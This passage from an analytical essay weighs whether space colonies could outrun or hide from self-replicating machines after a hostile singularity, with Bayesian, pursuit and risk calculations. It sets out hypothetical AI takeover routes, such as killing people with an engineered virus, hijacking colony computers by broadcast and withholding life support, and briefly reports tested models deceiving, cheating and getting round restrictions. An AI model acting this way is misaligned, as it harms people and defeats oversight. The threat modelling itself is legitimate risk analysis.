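If careful probes have been here, evidence of their visit may remain. Ellery expects that they would have gone where metals are plentiful, but he doubts that anyone could recognise a mined asteroid, because the remains would look much like what natural processes leave. He considers the Moon a better place to search. It would make a good manufacturing base, and a probe could use local materials to build a nuclear reactor there, similar to Magnox, an early British type.

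A reactor splits uranium into lighter elements, some of which end up as neodymium-144 and barium-137. Ellery therefore proposes measuring the ratios of these isotopes to thorium-232 in lunar material. An unusual ratio could survive long after the reactor had crumbled, though geologists would have to rule out natural causes. The test requires no assumptions about what the visitors wanted or whether they meant to be found.

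His other suggestion, which assumes much more, is that a probe might have buried gifts on the Moon, where only a technically advanced species could reach them, in exchange for the materials it took. He thinks the obvious gift would be a universal constructor, the kind of machine von Neumann described. Anyone who found one would have to decide whether to switch on a self-replicating machine of unknown design.

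Ivliev suggests also searching asteroids, stable orbits and the Trojan regions, where small bodies share a planet's orbit. He accepts that quiet expansion is hard to distinguish from no expansion, which makes the idea difficult to refute at present. If careful searches of these places found nothing, *s* would rise, and the lack of detected probes would be stronger evidence.

### Would building the machines be good news?

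In his 2020 lecture, Miller compared humanity to a climber who is about to go up a mountain and believes that everyone who tried it before died on the way. The comparison fits if the great filter lies ahead of us. If the filter lies behind us, for instance because life hardly ever starts, nobody has died on the mountain because nobody else has reached it. Miller and Felton (2017) apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to this kind of question in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*.

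One argument of this kind favours building self-replicating spacecraft. Nobody else seems to have launched one successfully, so if humans did, they would have got past the point where others failed, and a future catastrophe would look much less likely. In the following example, people start out undecided about whether the filter is early or late. Civilisations like ours have a one in two chance of launching a working self-replicating probe if the filter is early, and a one in a thousand chance if it is late.

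| | Filter behind us | Filter ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a successful launch | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Belief after a successful launch | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Belief if no launch ever succeeds | 33% | 67% |

Bayes' rule gives the 0.2% as

(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.5).

Some supporters think that even a convincing design would provide much of this reassurance, and they want serious design work to start soon. They compare this work to the search for large asteroids, which greatly reduced the estimated risk of an impact even though astronomers moved none of them.

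Critics object that people cannot learn from evidence they have manufactured. The objection holds for the decision to start such a project, which reveals little about where the filter lies. It is less convincing for a successful launch, because people cannot choose whether the probe works or whether they survive long enough to launch it. Still, nobody can expect the attempt to reduce belief in a late filter on average. Before the attempt, the chance of a successful launch is about 25%. Success would lower belief in a late filter from 50% to 0.2%, and failure would raise it to 67%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures average to the original 50%.

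A better estimate also would not change the dangers themselves. A nuclear war would be just as likely right after the launch as before it. The spacecraft could lower the real risk only through what it did, such as carrying people or supplies to a refuge. The better estimate might even raise the risk if it made people less careful.

The probes themselves may cause the catastrophe, by turning on their makers or attracting berserkers. If this happens after launch, the chance of a successful launch is 1 in 2 under both hypotheses, so a successful launch leaves the belief at 50%. Hurrying to build the probes for reassurance would bring any such catastrophe forward without making it less likely.

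The absence of alien probes is some evidence that machines rarely kill their makers and keep spreading, since if this happened often, some should have reached the solar system by now. Machines that kill their makers and then break down a few stars away could still be common, because they wouldn't have reached us.

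## Whether a colony could outrun or hide from the machines

The danger that Hassabis described to Musk would start on Earth, so the absence of alien probes is little evidence for or against it. In this scenario, people leave Earth, and some years later machines from Earth go after them. The colonists would survive only if they stayed ahead of the machines, avoided detection or gave the machines no reason to come.

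### The pursuit calculation

Suppose a colony ship leaves Earth at speed *v*_c, and a faster pursuer follows after a delay *D* at speed *v*_p. After *t* years the ship has covered *v*_c *t* and the pursuer *v*_p (*t* − *D*). The two distances become equal at

*t* = *v*_p *D* / (*v*_p − *v*_c),

and the pursuer catches the ship at a distance of

*v*_c *v*_p *D* / (*v*_p − *v*_c).

A ship flying at 0.05*c* with a 100-year head start is 5 light years away when the pursuer leaves. If the pursuer flies at 0.5*c*, it catches the ship about 5.6 light years from Earth, 111 years after the colonists left.

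| Colony's speed | Pursuer's speed | Head start | Distance at capture | Time since the colony left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05*c* | 0.5*c* | 100 years | 5.6 light years | 111 years |
| 0.05*c* | 0.99*c* | 100 years | 5.3 light years | 105 years |
| 0.05*c* | 0.1*c* | 100 years | 10 light years | 200 years |
| 0.05*c* | 0.5*c* | 1,000 years | 56 light years | 1,111 years |
| 0.45*c* | 0.5*c* | 100 years | 450 light years | 1,000 years |

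Once the pursuer is ten times as fast as the colony, making it even faster hardly shortens the time before capture, because most of that time is the colony's head start. The chase is long only when the two speeds are close.

The colony can reach a star first only if the star is closer than the distance at which the pursuer would catch up. In the first example, the colonists would reach Proxima Centauri after 85 years and have about 24 years there before the pursuer arrived. Stopping to build new ships would make them easier to catch. If they flew 10 light years between stars at 0.05*c* and spent 200 years at each one, their average speed would fall to 0.025*c*.

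A longer head start also gives engineers on Earth more time to improve their engines. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) studies the harmless version of this problem, in which a later, faster probe overtakes an earlier one. In a 1944 science fiction story by A. E. van Vogt, a crew spends 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled it.

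Heller compared the top speeds of vehicles from an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1 and found that they had doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, ships capable of 0.5*c* would appear 50 years after ships capable of 0.05*c*. A faster ship launched then could catch colonists who had left in the first slower ship when they were 2.8 light years from Earth. Heller does not predict that the trend will last, and the trend does not measure how quickly a superintelligent machine could improve an engine.

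The same calculation favours the colonists if the journey already takes less than about 22 years, because with speeds doubling every 15 years, nobody could then arrive sooner by waiting. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) also accepts that the advantage of leaving later must eventually run out. A colony ship would have to fly at about 0.2*c* to reach Proxima Centauri within 22 years. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) report in *The Search for Technosignatures* that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send gram-sized probes at that speed, has been discontinued.

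### Why the machines would be faster

A colony ship has to carry enough people to found a population, along with their air, food, living space and shielding. All of this adds mass, and for a given amount of energy a lighter craft goes faster. Heller calculates that 100 seconds of output from China's Three Gorges Dam could accelerate a one-kilogram probe to 0.7% of the speed of light, or a ten-gram probe to 7.1%.

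A 10,000-tonne colony ship at 0.05*c* has a kinetic energy of about 10²¹ joules. The same energy would accelerate an 80-tonne pursuer to 0.5*c*. Eighty tonnes is more than twice the launch mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe, which can brake at its destination and copy itself there.

Machines can also withstand much harder acceleration than people can. This saves little time, since even a ship that accelerates at one *g*, the strength of Earth's gravity, reaches 0.05*c* in 18 days. It matters more if a beam pushes the craft, because the beam must stay focused on the craft until it reaches full speed. At one *g*, the colony ship would travel almost twice as far as Pluto before it reached 0.05*c*. Some artillery shells carry electronics that survive 10,000 *g*, and a machine that tough could reach 0.5*c* within about the distance from Earth to the Sun.

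The builders of the pursuers could also accept losses that no colony could. They might send a hundred pursuers and need only one to arrive. A pursuer meant only to destroy the ship would not have to brake, and at these speeds each kilogram of it would hit with the energy of nearly three megatonnes of TNT.

Colonists could close most of the gap by sending only the information needed to reconstruct people at the destination, as Olson (2022) suggests in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. Estimates of the information in a human brain are often in the hundreds of terabytes, and a gram of DNA can store hundreds of times as much. Such a colony could be as light and fast as its pursuers. But it would need machines that could build a settlement and its inhabitants from local material, which is much the same technology the colonists were fleeing. They would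 also have to stop somewhere to live, and the pursuers could then catch up.

### The cosmic event horizon

Some people hope that the expansion of the universe could carry a colony permanently out of reach. Because the expansion is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach the farthest galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts it at 16.5 billion light years, measured in present-day distance. Most galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep images are already beyond it.

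Let *R* be this distance, rounded up to 17 billion light years. As Ord explains, a ship that always flies at a fixed fraction of the speed of light can eventually cover that fraction of *R*. The colony's limit is therefore (*v*_c/*c*)*R*. While the pursuer waits, the distance that light could still cover shrinks by about *cD*, so the pursuer's limit is (*v*_p/*c*)(*R* − *cD*). The colony escapes if its own limit is the larger of the two, which requires

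*v*_c/*v*_p > 1 − *cD*/*R*.

This simplified calculation assumes that both ships hold their speed forever and that the delay is short compared with the age of the universe.

| Head start | The colony must be no slower than the pursuer by more than |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000006% |
| 1 million years | 0.006% |
| 100 million years | 0.6% |
| 1 billion years | 6% |

Even a million-year head start helps only a colony that can fly almost as fast as its pursuer. If the pursuer flew at 0.5*c*, the colony would have to fly at 0.49997*c* or more. A colony flying at a tenth of its pursuer's speed would need a head start of about 40 billion years, allowing for the expansion of the universe during the wait.

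Ord uses the same physics to argue that humanity need not hurry to settle other galaxies, because a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of them out of reach. The same reasoning counts against a colony in flight, because the machines could also wait a million years and still reach nearly all of those galaxies.

The expansion of the universe would not help the colonists until they had left the Local Group, because gravity holds its galaxies together. The nearest large galaxy outside it is about 6 million light years away, which would take 120 million years to reach at 0.05*c*. After that, they would need a continuing supply of energy to maintain their speed, because expansion gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. They could settle safely only in a galaxy that the pursuers could never reach. If the pursuers travelled at 0.5*c*, that galaxy would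 have to be more than about 8.5 billion light years away, and only colonists travelling almost as fast could get there.

The horizon may not last. It exists because dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, appears to keep a constant density. But measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, now suggest that dark energy is weakening. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one model in which it weakens and found a 93.8% probability that the expansion would eventually reverse and the universe collapse. That figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and in the single best fit the universe does not collapse. However, the evidence for some weakening no longer rests only on supernovae, which may be hard to compare at different distances.

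*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures given these measurements. If dark energy strengthens again, the expansion could eventually tear everything apart. If its density falls below zero, the universe collapses. In both cases the colony is eventually destroyed, even if nobody catches it. If dark energy fades almost to nothing but stays positive, the universe survives but the horizon disappears. Given enough time, light could then reach any galaxy, and so could a pursuer travelling faster than the colony.

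### Hiding

Colonists who could not outrun the machines might try to hide. According to Vidal and colleagues, a spacecraft may be visible only while it speeds up, slows down or turns. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) reports the physicist Robert Zubrin's finding that a starship's engine could be detectable from hundreds of light years away and its low-frequency radio emission from thousands. The strongest radio emission would come from a magnetic sail, which brakes a ship by dragging on the thin gas between the stars. Such a sail would save the colonists fuel but make their arrival easier to detect.

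Accelerating the 10,000-tonne ship to 0.05*c* in 18 days would take at least 700 terawatts, about 35 times as much power as humanity now uses. Spreading the acceleration over ten years would take less than 4 terawatts. The launch would be dimmer, but observers would have ten years to notice it.

A machine built a century after the launch could not see it, because the light would have passed long before. It would have to rely on records. A project on this scale would leave budgets, drawings, telescope images and thousands of people who knew where the ship was going. Removing all this evidence would be very difficult, and would not help much if the ship had gone somewhere close. There are only about a hundred stars within 20 light years, and a machine that could build interstellar probes could send one to each. There are roughly 17 million stars within 1,000 light years, which would make the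 ship harder to find, but at 0.05*c* it would take 20,000 years to reach the edge of that region. A civilisation with the launch capacity that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could search all of them anyway.

A ship that stayed between the stars would be harder to find. A ship carrying 10,000 people who each used 10 kilowatts would give off 100 megawatts of waste heat. From a light year away, a telescope with a mirror one kilometre across would collect three or four infrared photons from it each second. Machines could build many such telescopes, but they would still have to pick out the ship from everything else in the sky. The ship could also change course. A sideways push of one kilometre a second would move it more than 30 million kilometres from its expected position within a year, though firing the engine might reveal it. A straight course would also be a clue, since Vidal and colleagues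 suggest looking for fast objects whose paths begin and end at stars.

The pursuer would be harder to hide than the colony. Gas between the stars heats the front of a moving craft, and *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (2020) examines whether telescopes could detect the resulting glow. The heating grows roughly with the cube of the speed, so each square metre of the front receives about a thousand times as much heat at 0.5*c* as at 0.05*c*.

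Settlers on a planet could easily hide their waste heat at first. A town that gave off 100 megawatts would add about a billionth to the heat of a planet like Earth. They would also have to stop transmitting, even to friends at home, and be careful about what they received. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that an alien AI might broadcast a program that takes over the computers of anyone who downloads it. An AI on Earth could do the same to a colony, and its signal would travel faster than any ship. A settlement that cut off all communication would be safe from that kind of attack, but it would miss any warning or news that the danger had passed.

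### The dark forest

One of Naudé's two main arguments that an alien AI would threaten humanity draws on the "dark forest", an idea from a novel by Liu Cixin. In it, every civilisation hides like a hunter at night because any other might kill it. The argument assumes that no civilisation can be certain of another's intentions across interstellar distances, and that a weak civilisation might suddenly become strong. Naudé, an economist, applies this to AI because he expects any advanced alien civilisation to consist of machines.

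He presents the argument as a game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien AI that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or attack. In the game, the AI gains nothing by replying or staying silent, while attacking removes a future threat. Attacking is therefore the AI's best choice, and Earth does best to stay silent.

The result depends on the payoffs, and the AI would reply if contact were worth more to it than removing the threat. Naudé notes that an attack might reveal the attacker's position to others, although the game includes no penalty for attacking. He warns that the reasoning may project human fears onto machines, which might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other.

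A colony from Earth would go silent too late to hide that humans exist. The argument is more useful for explaining why a machine might chase people who have nothing it wants. The colonists might one day build a rival AI, and they could not easily prove that they wouldn't. A machine on Earth would have to wait years for any answer they sent, and then decide whether to believe it.

### Whether the machines would bother

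Powerful societies sometimes leave small, remote ones alone. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean reject contact with outsiders. India could easily take the island but forbids anyone to approach it. A distant colony might be even less trouble to an AI, and the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing it.

But the islanders are safe because a government chooses to protect them and their land contains little that anyone needs. Isolated peoples in the Amazon have lost land to loggers and gold miners who had no particular wish to harm them. The comparison also holds only if the machine leaves people alone, and the colonists are fleeing one that does not. If it took Earth for its matter and energy, it would have the same reason to take another planet. Reaching a distant planet would take more time and energy, but probably not enough to matter to a machine that could launch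 probes in huge numbers.

Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet might expand. Olson quotes Bostrom's argument that such a machine could use distant resources to build computers and stronger defences for its home. Olson adds that this reason applies only within a certain distance, because a settlement too far away to send a signal back would be useless to the machine. If the machines spread at 0.5*c*, that limit is about 5.5 billion light years away, and a colony would have to fly at more than a third of the speed of light to get past it. The limit would not apply if each new group of machines had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy.

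Where people would be safest depends partly on the machines' motive. A machine seeking raw material would gain little by chasing a 10,000-tonne ship, since an asteroid a kilometre across has about 100,000 times the mass. It would target the planets and asteroids around a star, so colonists would be in more danger after settling than while travelling. A machine that feared rivals would have reason to chase the ship as well.

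A machine with a limited task might never leave Earth. It could wreck the planet, finish or fail at its task, and stop. This is the best case for the colonists, because they would only need a settlement that can survive without Earth and would not have to outrun or hide from the machine.

### What distance still buys

A colony that cannot escape may at least see the machines coming. If it is at a distance *d* and sees the launch, its warning time is

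*d*(1/*v*_p − 1/*c*).

A colony that saw a pursuer leave the Solar System at 0.5*c* would have one year of warning for every light year of distance, so a colony at Proxima Centauri would have a little over four years. If the pursuer travelled at 0.99*c*, that colony would have about 15 days. If the colonists fled at 0.05*c* as soon as they saw a pursuer leave at 0.5*c*, they would delay capture by less than six months. They could use the time better by preparing defences or scattering into smaller groups.

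A colony might also get no warning. Ord points out that an expanding civilisation could hide by postponing any activity that would be visible from far away. Small, discreet probes like those Ivliev describes would also be hard to detect, so a colony that relied on warning would need to keep watching for them.

Distance gives much better protection against machines that spread without chasing anyone. In the earlier example of probes that stop for 500 years at each star, the front advances at only 0.017*c*, so a colony ship at 0.05*c* would outrun it. With a 100-year head start, the ship would reach a star 100 light years away after 2,000 years, about 4,100 years before the front. In Kowald's model, faults stop the probes within 225 light years of home, so people who settled beyond that distance would never meet them.

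## How the danger depends on the outcome of a singularity

Whether anything chases the colonists depends largely on what happens on Earth after they leave. There may be no technological singularity. If there is one, the most capable machines it produces may protect people, destroy them or do something in between. The prospects for self-replicating machines and colonies differ between these cases.

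### No singularity

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, describe four kinds of long-term future, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through new technology, or spreads into space. They doubt that the first can last very long. Without a singularity, the main question is therefore whether a catastrophe comes before people have settled other worlds.

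Self-replicating machines would arrive slowly, because human engineers would have to solve each remaining problem themselves, such as making microchips from asteroid rock. People could stop the early machines by withholding imported parts. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues that a space industry able to expand itself would need only the kind of automation that factories already use, not general AI, and concludes that it would therefore be no threat by itself. This goes too far, because a simple mining machine with no limit on copying could still be dangerous, although it could not outwit the people trying to stop it.

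Ordinary catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered disease, would be the greater danger. Space industry could help with some natural catastrophes. It could build enough spacecraft to find threatening asteroids and change their orbits. If ash from a supervolcano blocked the sunlight, power stations in orbit could beam power through it as microwaves. According to the same paper, a few colonies on Mars would help much less, because they would still depend on Earth.

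A self-sustaining colony could help survivors on Earth rebuild. Baum and colleagues think that people who lost agriculture in a catastrophe would probably develop it again, but they are much less confident about industry. Industry has started only once, in Britain, and people have already used the most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores. A colony with working factories could send the survivors machines and engineers, which would help them far more than an archive.

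### A benign singularity

In a benign singularity, AI could do most of what space colonies are meant to do. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a superintelligent AI with the right goals could protect people from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, or settle space for them. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, five speakers say that superintelligent AI would help humanity deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered disease, and four say that machines would make it much easier to carry life beyond Earth.

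The AI could also police self-replicating machines. It would have to watch for unexplained launches, mining and waste heat, and act before their number had doubled many times.

A large lead would make this easier. Suppose that the AI has 1,000 machines for every rogue one, and that its machines double every 1.1 years while the rogue ones double every year. The rogue machines catch up after *t* years, where

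*t* − *t*/1.1 = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.

That gives about 110 years, twice as long as rogue machines starting from a 100-tonne seed would need to consume the asteroid belt at the same rate.

Other stars are too far away for the AI to police from Earth, so it would have to station copies of itself there. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes the requirements for governing a whole galaxy as extremely demanding.

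Colonies would be easiest to build after a benign singularity, when people needed them least for survival. Baum and colleagues suggest that it may be worth developing transformative technology before a major effort to settle space, because the technology could make settlement much easier. But people who waited would have no refuge if the technology turned out to be hostile.

The protection a benign AI could offer is also a poor reason to hurry to build one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1%. If natural disasters were the only other existential risk, the delay would raise the risk from them by 0.0001%.

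### A hostile singularity

An AI could turn against people without hating them. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests that a superintelligent AI might see people as a nuisance because they use so much energy and space. It could kill them quickly, for example with an engineered virus.

Settlers on Mars might survive the virus by closing their ports, but the AI would control whatever industry was left on Earth and could send self-replicating machines after them. Faster machines would probably catch even a colony at a nearby star, unless the AI broke down, had no reason to follow or did not know where to look.

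### Mixed outcomes

Several powerful AIs might compete. Garrett warns in The Conversation that countries may hand more and more military power to AI systems, and that a war between these systems could destroy both civilisation and the AIs. A self-sustaining colony could survive such a war if the fighting did not reach it.

Competition would also make self-replicating machines more likely. If two powers each have machines that double every year, the one that starts a year earlier has twice as many for as long as both keep growing. Each power therefore has a reason to start before its rival and to leave out safeguards that would slow the copying. Settlers in the asteroid belt would live among the raw materials both sides wanted.

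The machines might instead be indifferent to people. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports a suggestion that only a small share of possible AIs would be malevolent, so people might get a neutral or helpful one by luck. But an AI like Bostrom's calculating device would be lethal without being malevolent. A colony on Mars might survive indefinitely if the AI needed only the matter and energy Earth could supply, but no refuge in the solar system would be safe if it needed all the Sun's light.

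### The dilemma

The different outcomes suggest a simple argument against escape:

1. If a singularity is benign, people will not need to escape.
2. If it is hostile, escape will not save them.
3. A singularity will be either benign or hostile.
4. Preparing to escape is therefore pointless.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are too strong. A singularity may never happen, or it may have a mixed outcome. People have to start building a colony long before they know which outcome they will get, so a colony may be worth building even if it turns out to be unnecessary, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down.

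A hostile AI might also kill everyone on Earth while its power stations and chip factories still needed human workers. It would then stop working within months or years, perhaps before it could reach Mars. A very capable AI would probably avoid this mistake by waiting until robots could do the work. A colony is therefore more likely to outlast an AI that can kill billions of people but doesn't plan well.

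People could misuse machines even if the machines had no hostile goals. Olson expects someone to launch self-replicating craft across the universe late this century, and thinks a religious cult is more likely to do it than scientists. Baum and colleagues add that a small group in control of transformative technology could use it for its own benefit at everyone else's expense. A protective AI would have to stop such people even if they owned the computers it ran on. A colony outside their control might survive, but not if they had AI and spacecraft that could follow the colonists.

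A protector might also change. Its goals could drift as it redesigned itself, or somebody might gain control of it. If it has a constant probability *h* of failing each year, the chance that it still works after *t* years is

e^(−*ht*).

If *h*, the protector's annual chance of failing, is 1 in 100,000, it has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 100,000. Colonies that relied on the same protector would lose it at the same time as Earth, so its failure is a common-cause risk. They would be safer only if they had defences of their own.

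Finally, the colonies might build AI themselves. A benign singularity on Earth would not guarantee that an AI developed on Mars was benign. Settlers short of workers would have a strong reason to develop one, even if their colony had been founded to get away from AI. In the dilemma, escape is useless at worst, but if the colony's own AI became hostile, escape would have made people less safe.

### An illustrative sum

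The value of a colony can be worked out by weighting what it achieves in each outcome by the probability of that outcome. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ*, and colonies lower the risk of extinction in it from *rᵢ* to *sᵢ*, the total gain is

*G* = Σ *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *sᵢ*).

All the inputs in the following example are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. The risks cover the next few centuries.

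| Outcome | Assumed probability | Extinction risk without colonies | Extinction risk with colonies | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singularity | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Benign singularity | 60% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Hostile singularity | 20% | 95% | 94% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Total | 100% | 21.6% | 20.1% | 1.5 percentage points |

Two thirds of the gain from colonies comes from the case with no singularity, although that case accounts for less than a tenth of the total risk. Colonies help most with ordinary catastrophes and do almost nothing against a hostile singularity, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the risk.

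A gain of 1.5 percentage points would still be large, since it would mean one fewer extinction in every 67 such futures. But people could get the same gain as from all the colonies by shifting 1.6 percentage points of probability from a hostile singularity to a benign one. The risk of extinction is 95% in the hostile case and 1% in the benign case, so each point shifted lowers the total risk by 0.94 points.

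The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| No singularity is 60% likely and a benign one 20% | 3.3 |
| No singularity is 2% likely and a benign one 78% | 0.7 |
| A hostile singularity is 60% likely and a benign one 20% | 1.7 |
| Colonies cut the risk in a hostile singularity from 95% to 85% | 3.3 |
| Mixed outcomes take 20 points from a benign singularity, and colonies cut the risk in them from 30% to 20% | 3.4 |
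| Colonies raise the risk in a benign singularity from 1% to 3% | 0 |
| Colonies never become self-sustaining | 0 |

Making a hostile singularity three times as likely raises the total risk to about 59% but hardly changes the value of colonies. Fear of hostile AI is therefore a weak argument for building colonies, unless they are much more likely to survive it than the example assumes. Mixed outcomes matter more, supplying 2 of the 3.4 points in that row, because colonies have a reasonable chance of surviving a war between AIs or an AI that stays on Earth.

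If colonies add just two percentage points of risk to the benign outcome, for instance by building their own AI, they cancel everything they gain in the other outcomes. This happens because the benign outcome has such a large weight.

Evidence about present AI systems does little to settle the probabilities. In tests, models have deceived people, cheated at tasks and got round restrictions, so training does not reliably give them the intended goals. The same models usually do what people ask. Neither finding shows what a far more capable AI would do if it could build its own factories and no longer needed people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Tests of single models also reveal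 little about whether several AI powers would end up at war.

### Whether colonies could be ready in time

The example assumes that self-sustaining colonies exist before the danger arrives. Garrett argues that they probably won't. AI research depends mostly on data and computing, so it can move very fast, while space settlement has to deal with energy, materials, human health and a harsh environment. Garrett thinks a singularity could come within a few decades, but self-sustaining settlements may take many decades or even centuries.

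Garrett proposes that AI destroys nearly every civilisation before it can settle other planets. If so, civilisations would remain detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years. Using optimistic estimates of how often civilisations arise, he calculates that only one or two would exist in the galaxy at any time. In his article for The Conversation, he shortens the period to less than a century, from 1960, when people could first send and receive signals between the stars, to about 2040, when he expects superintelligent AI.

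This is a doubtful explanation for the absence of aliens, since the AIs should have spread and become visible themselves. The comparison of speeds is more convincing. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were doing a growing share of AI research, while nobody had lived beyond low Earth orbit.

Plans for space are ambitious but at an early stage. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon, the first people in more than half a century to do so. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) reports that the next crew, in summer 2027, will stay in Earth orbit to practise docking with two lunar landers. NASA plans to land astronauts in 2028. It expected the first launch for its Moon base, which would carry a rover and experiments but no people, by the end of 2026.

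In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, as Schneid (2026) reported in *Time*. He thought the city could take less than ten years to build, compared with more than twenty for one on Mars. He had earlier planned to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028, but now expected the first flights there to leave in about five to seven years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*.

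In July, Elon Musk hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reports that Musk called the number rather outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon. *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (dpa-AFX, 2026) says that he wants settlements on the Moon and Mars to be self-sustaining.

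Even on Musk's timetable, a city on Mars would come after Garrett's date for superintelligence. Independent estimates are longer. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites research by Cannon and Britt estimating that a Martian colony would need at least 100 years to become able to feed a million people. If work started in 2033, the colony would reach that point in 2133 at the earliest, more than 90 years after 2040. A smaller town could feed itself sooner, but it would have fewer people to make medicines, microchips and spare parts.

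A city on the Moon might be ready earlier than one on Mars, but an attacker on Earth could reach it within days. The Moon also has very little carbon and nitrogen, which people need to grow food, so a lunar city might depend on imports for longer than a Martian one.

If superintelligence comes around 2040, colonies will probably be too late to help against it. If there is no singularity, they could still be ready for later catastrophes, and the example gives them most of their value in that case. AI could speed up their construction, and Garrett notes the irony that it will probably be an important tool for settling space. But the more a colony relies on AI to be finished quickly, the less independent of AI it will be.

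### Learning from other worlds' failures

Garrett hopes that if AI destroyed the people on one planet, those elsewhere could survive and learn from the mistake. Researchers could also use remote settlements to study advanced AI without putting everyone at risk.

Suppose that two worlds each develop advanced AI, and that each has a probability *f* of a failure that kills its people. An AI that has done this then has a probability *s* of reaching the other world and killing everyone there as well. The probability that both populations die is

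*f*² + 2*f*(1 − *f*)*s*.

With only one world, the probability would be *f*. Two worlds are therefore safer only if *s* is below one half, whatever the value of *f*. A failure somewhere is more likely when two worlds run the experiment, so the second world helps only if a failure usually stays where it began. If *f* is 20%, an *s* of 10% lowers the risk to about 7%, but an *s* of 90% raises it to about 33%.

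The result improves if one world waits. Suppose that Mars develops advanced AI only if Earth's has failed without reaching Mars, and that the lesson reduces its own probability of failure to *g*. If Earth's AI succeeds, it protects both worlds. The risk is then

*f*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*),

which can never be greater than *f*. With *f* at 20%, *s* at 50% and *g* at 5%, it is 10.5%.

The settlers would have to learn the right lesson from what happened on Earth, which might stop transmitting within hours, and keep the AI out while they studied it. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about a terabyte. At 5 megabits a second, about the best rate from present Mars orbiters, it could reach Mars in under three weeks, while a ship would take roughly seven months. A colony that relied on AI would have many computers suitable for running it.

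### Colonies that depend on AI

Current plans would bring AI to the colonies before people. "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up," Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told the *New York Post* (Zimmerman, 2026). The article, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*, describes a proposed network of 100,000 satellites that would provide computing power for AI devices on Earth and the Moon. Cantrell said it makes little sense to put a very capable AI inside every robot when the satellites can do the computing centrally.

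Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX presented a satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing power, ahead of an application for up to a million of them, which would together provide about 120 gigawatts. In the long term, SpaceX plans to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon and use an electromagnetic launcher there to send AI satellites into deep space. Ivliev stresses that these are commercial targets and that nobody has shown they are achievable. If even part of the plan succeeds, a hostile AI could already control the machines around settlers in space, so it would not have to follow them there.

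Central computing would make the robots cheaper, but a single fault or attack could then affect all of them. People on Earth can usually survive a few days without electricity. In a Moon town, the central computer might control the air, water, heating and every robot able to repair them. An AI running that computer could kill the settlers without weapons, just by no longer maintaining these systems.

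Missions to other stars would depend on AI even more. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) estimates that sending people would require around 100 tonnes per person, which makes it attractive to send an AI ahead to build their colony. The probe would mine local resources and set up a supply chain that could copy itself. In another version, the ship carries only human cells, and the AI raises the first children at the destination. These children would depend on the AI for food, air and everything they knew about Earth. If the AI's goals were wrong, the children might never find out, and they would have nobody to help them.

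If Earth and the colonies used the same AI, a hidden flaw could cause failures in both places. Different AIs would be less likely to fail together, but using more of them would create more chances for one to fail. Settlers could cut the connection to Earth, refuse software updates and keep manual controls for air and power, but none of this would remove a flaw that was already in the machines when they arrived.

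The safest choice would be to build the colony using only simple automation, which *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* suggests is possible. Such a colony would be independent of AI as well as Earth. But it would take much longer to become self-sustaining, because it would need far more human workers, all of whom would have to travel from Earth or grow up in the colony.

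## Whether spreading out lowers or raises the total risk

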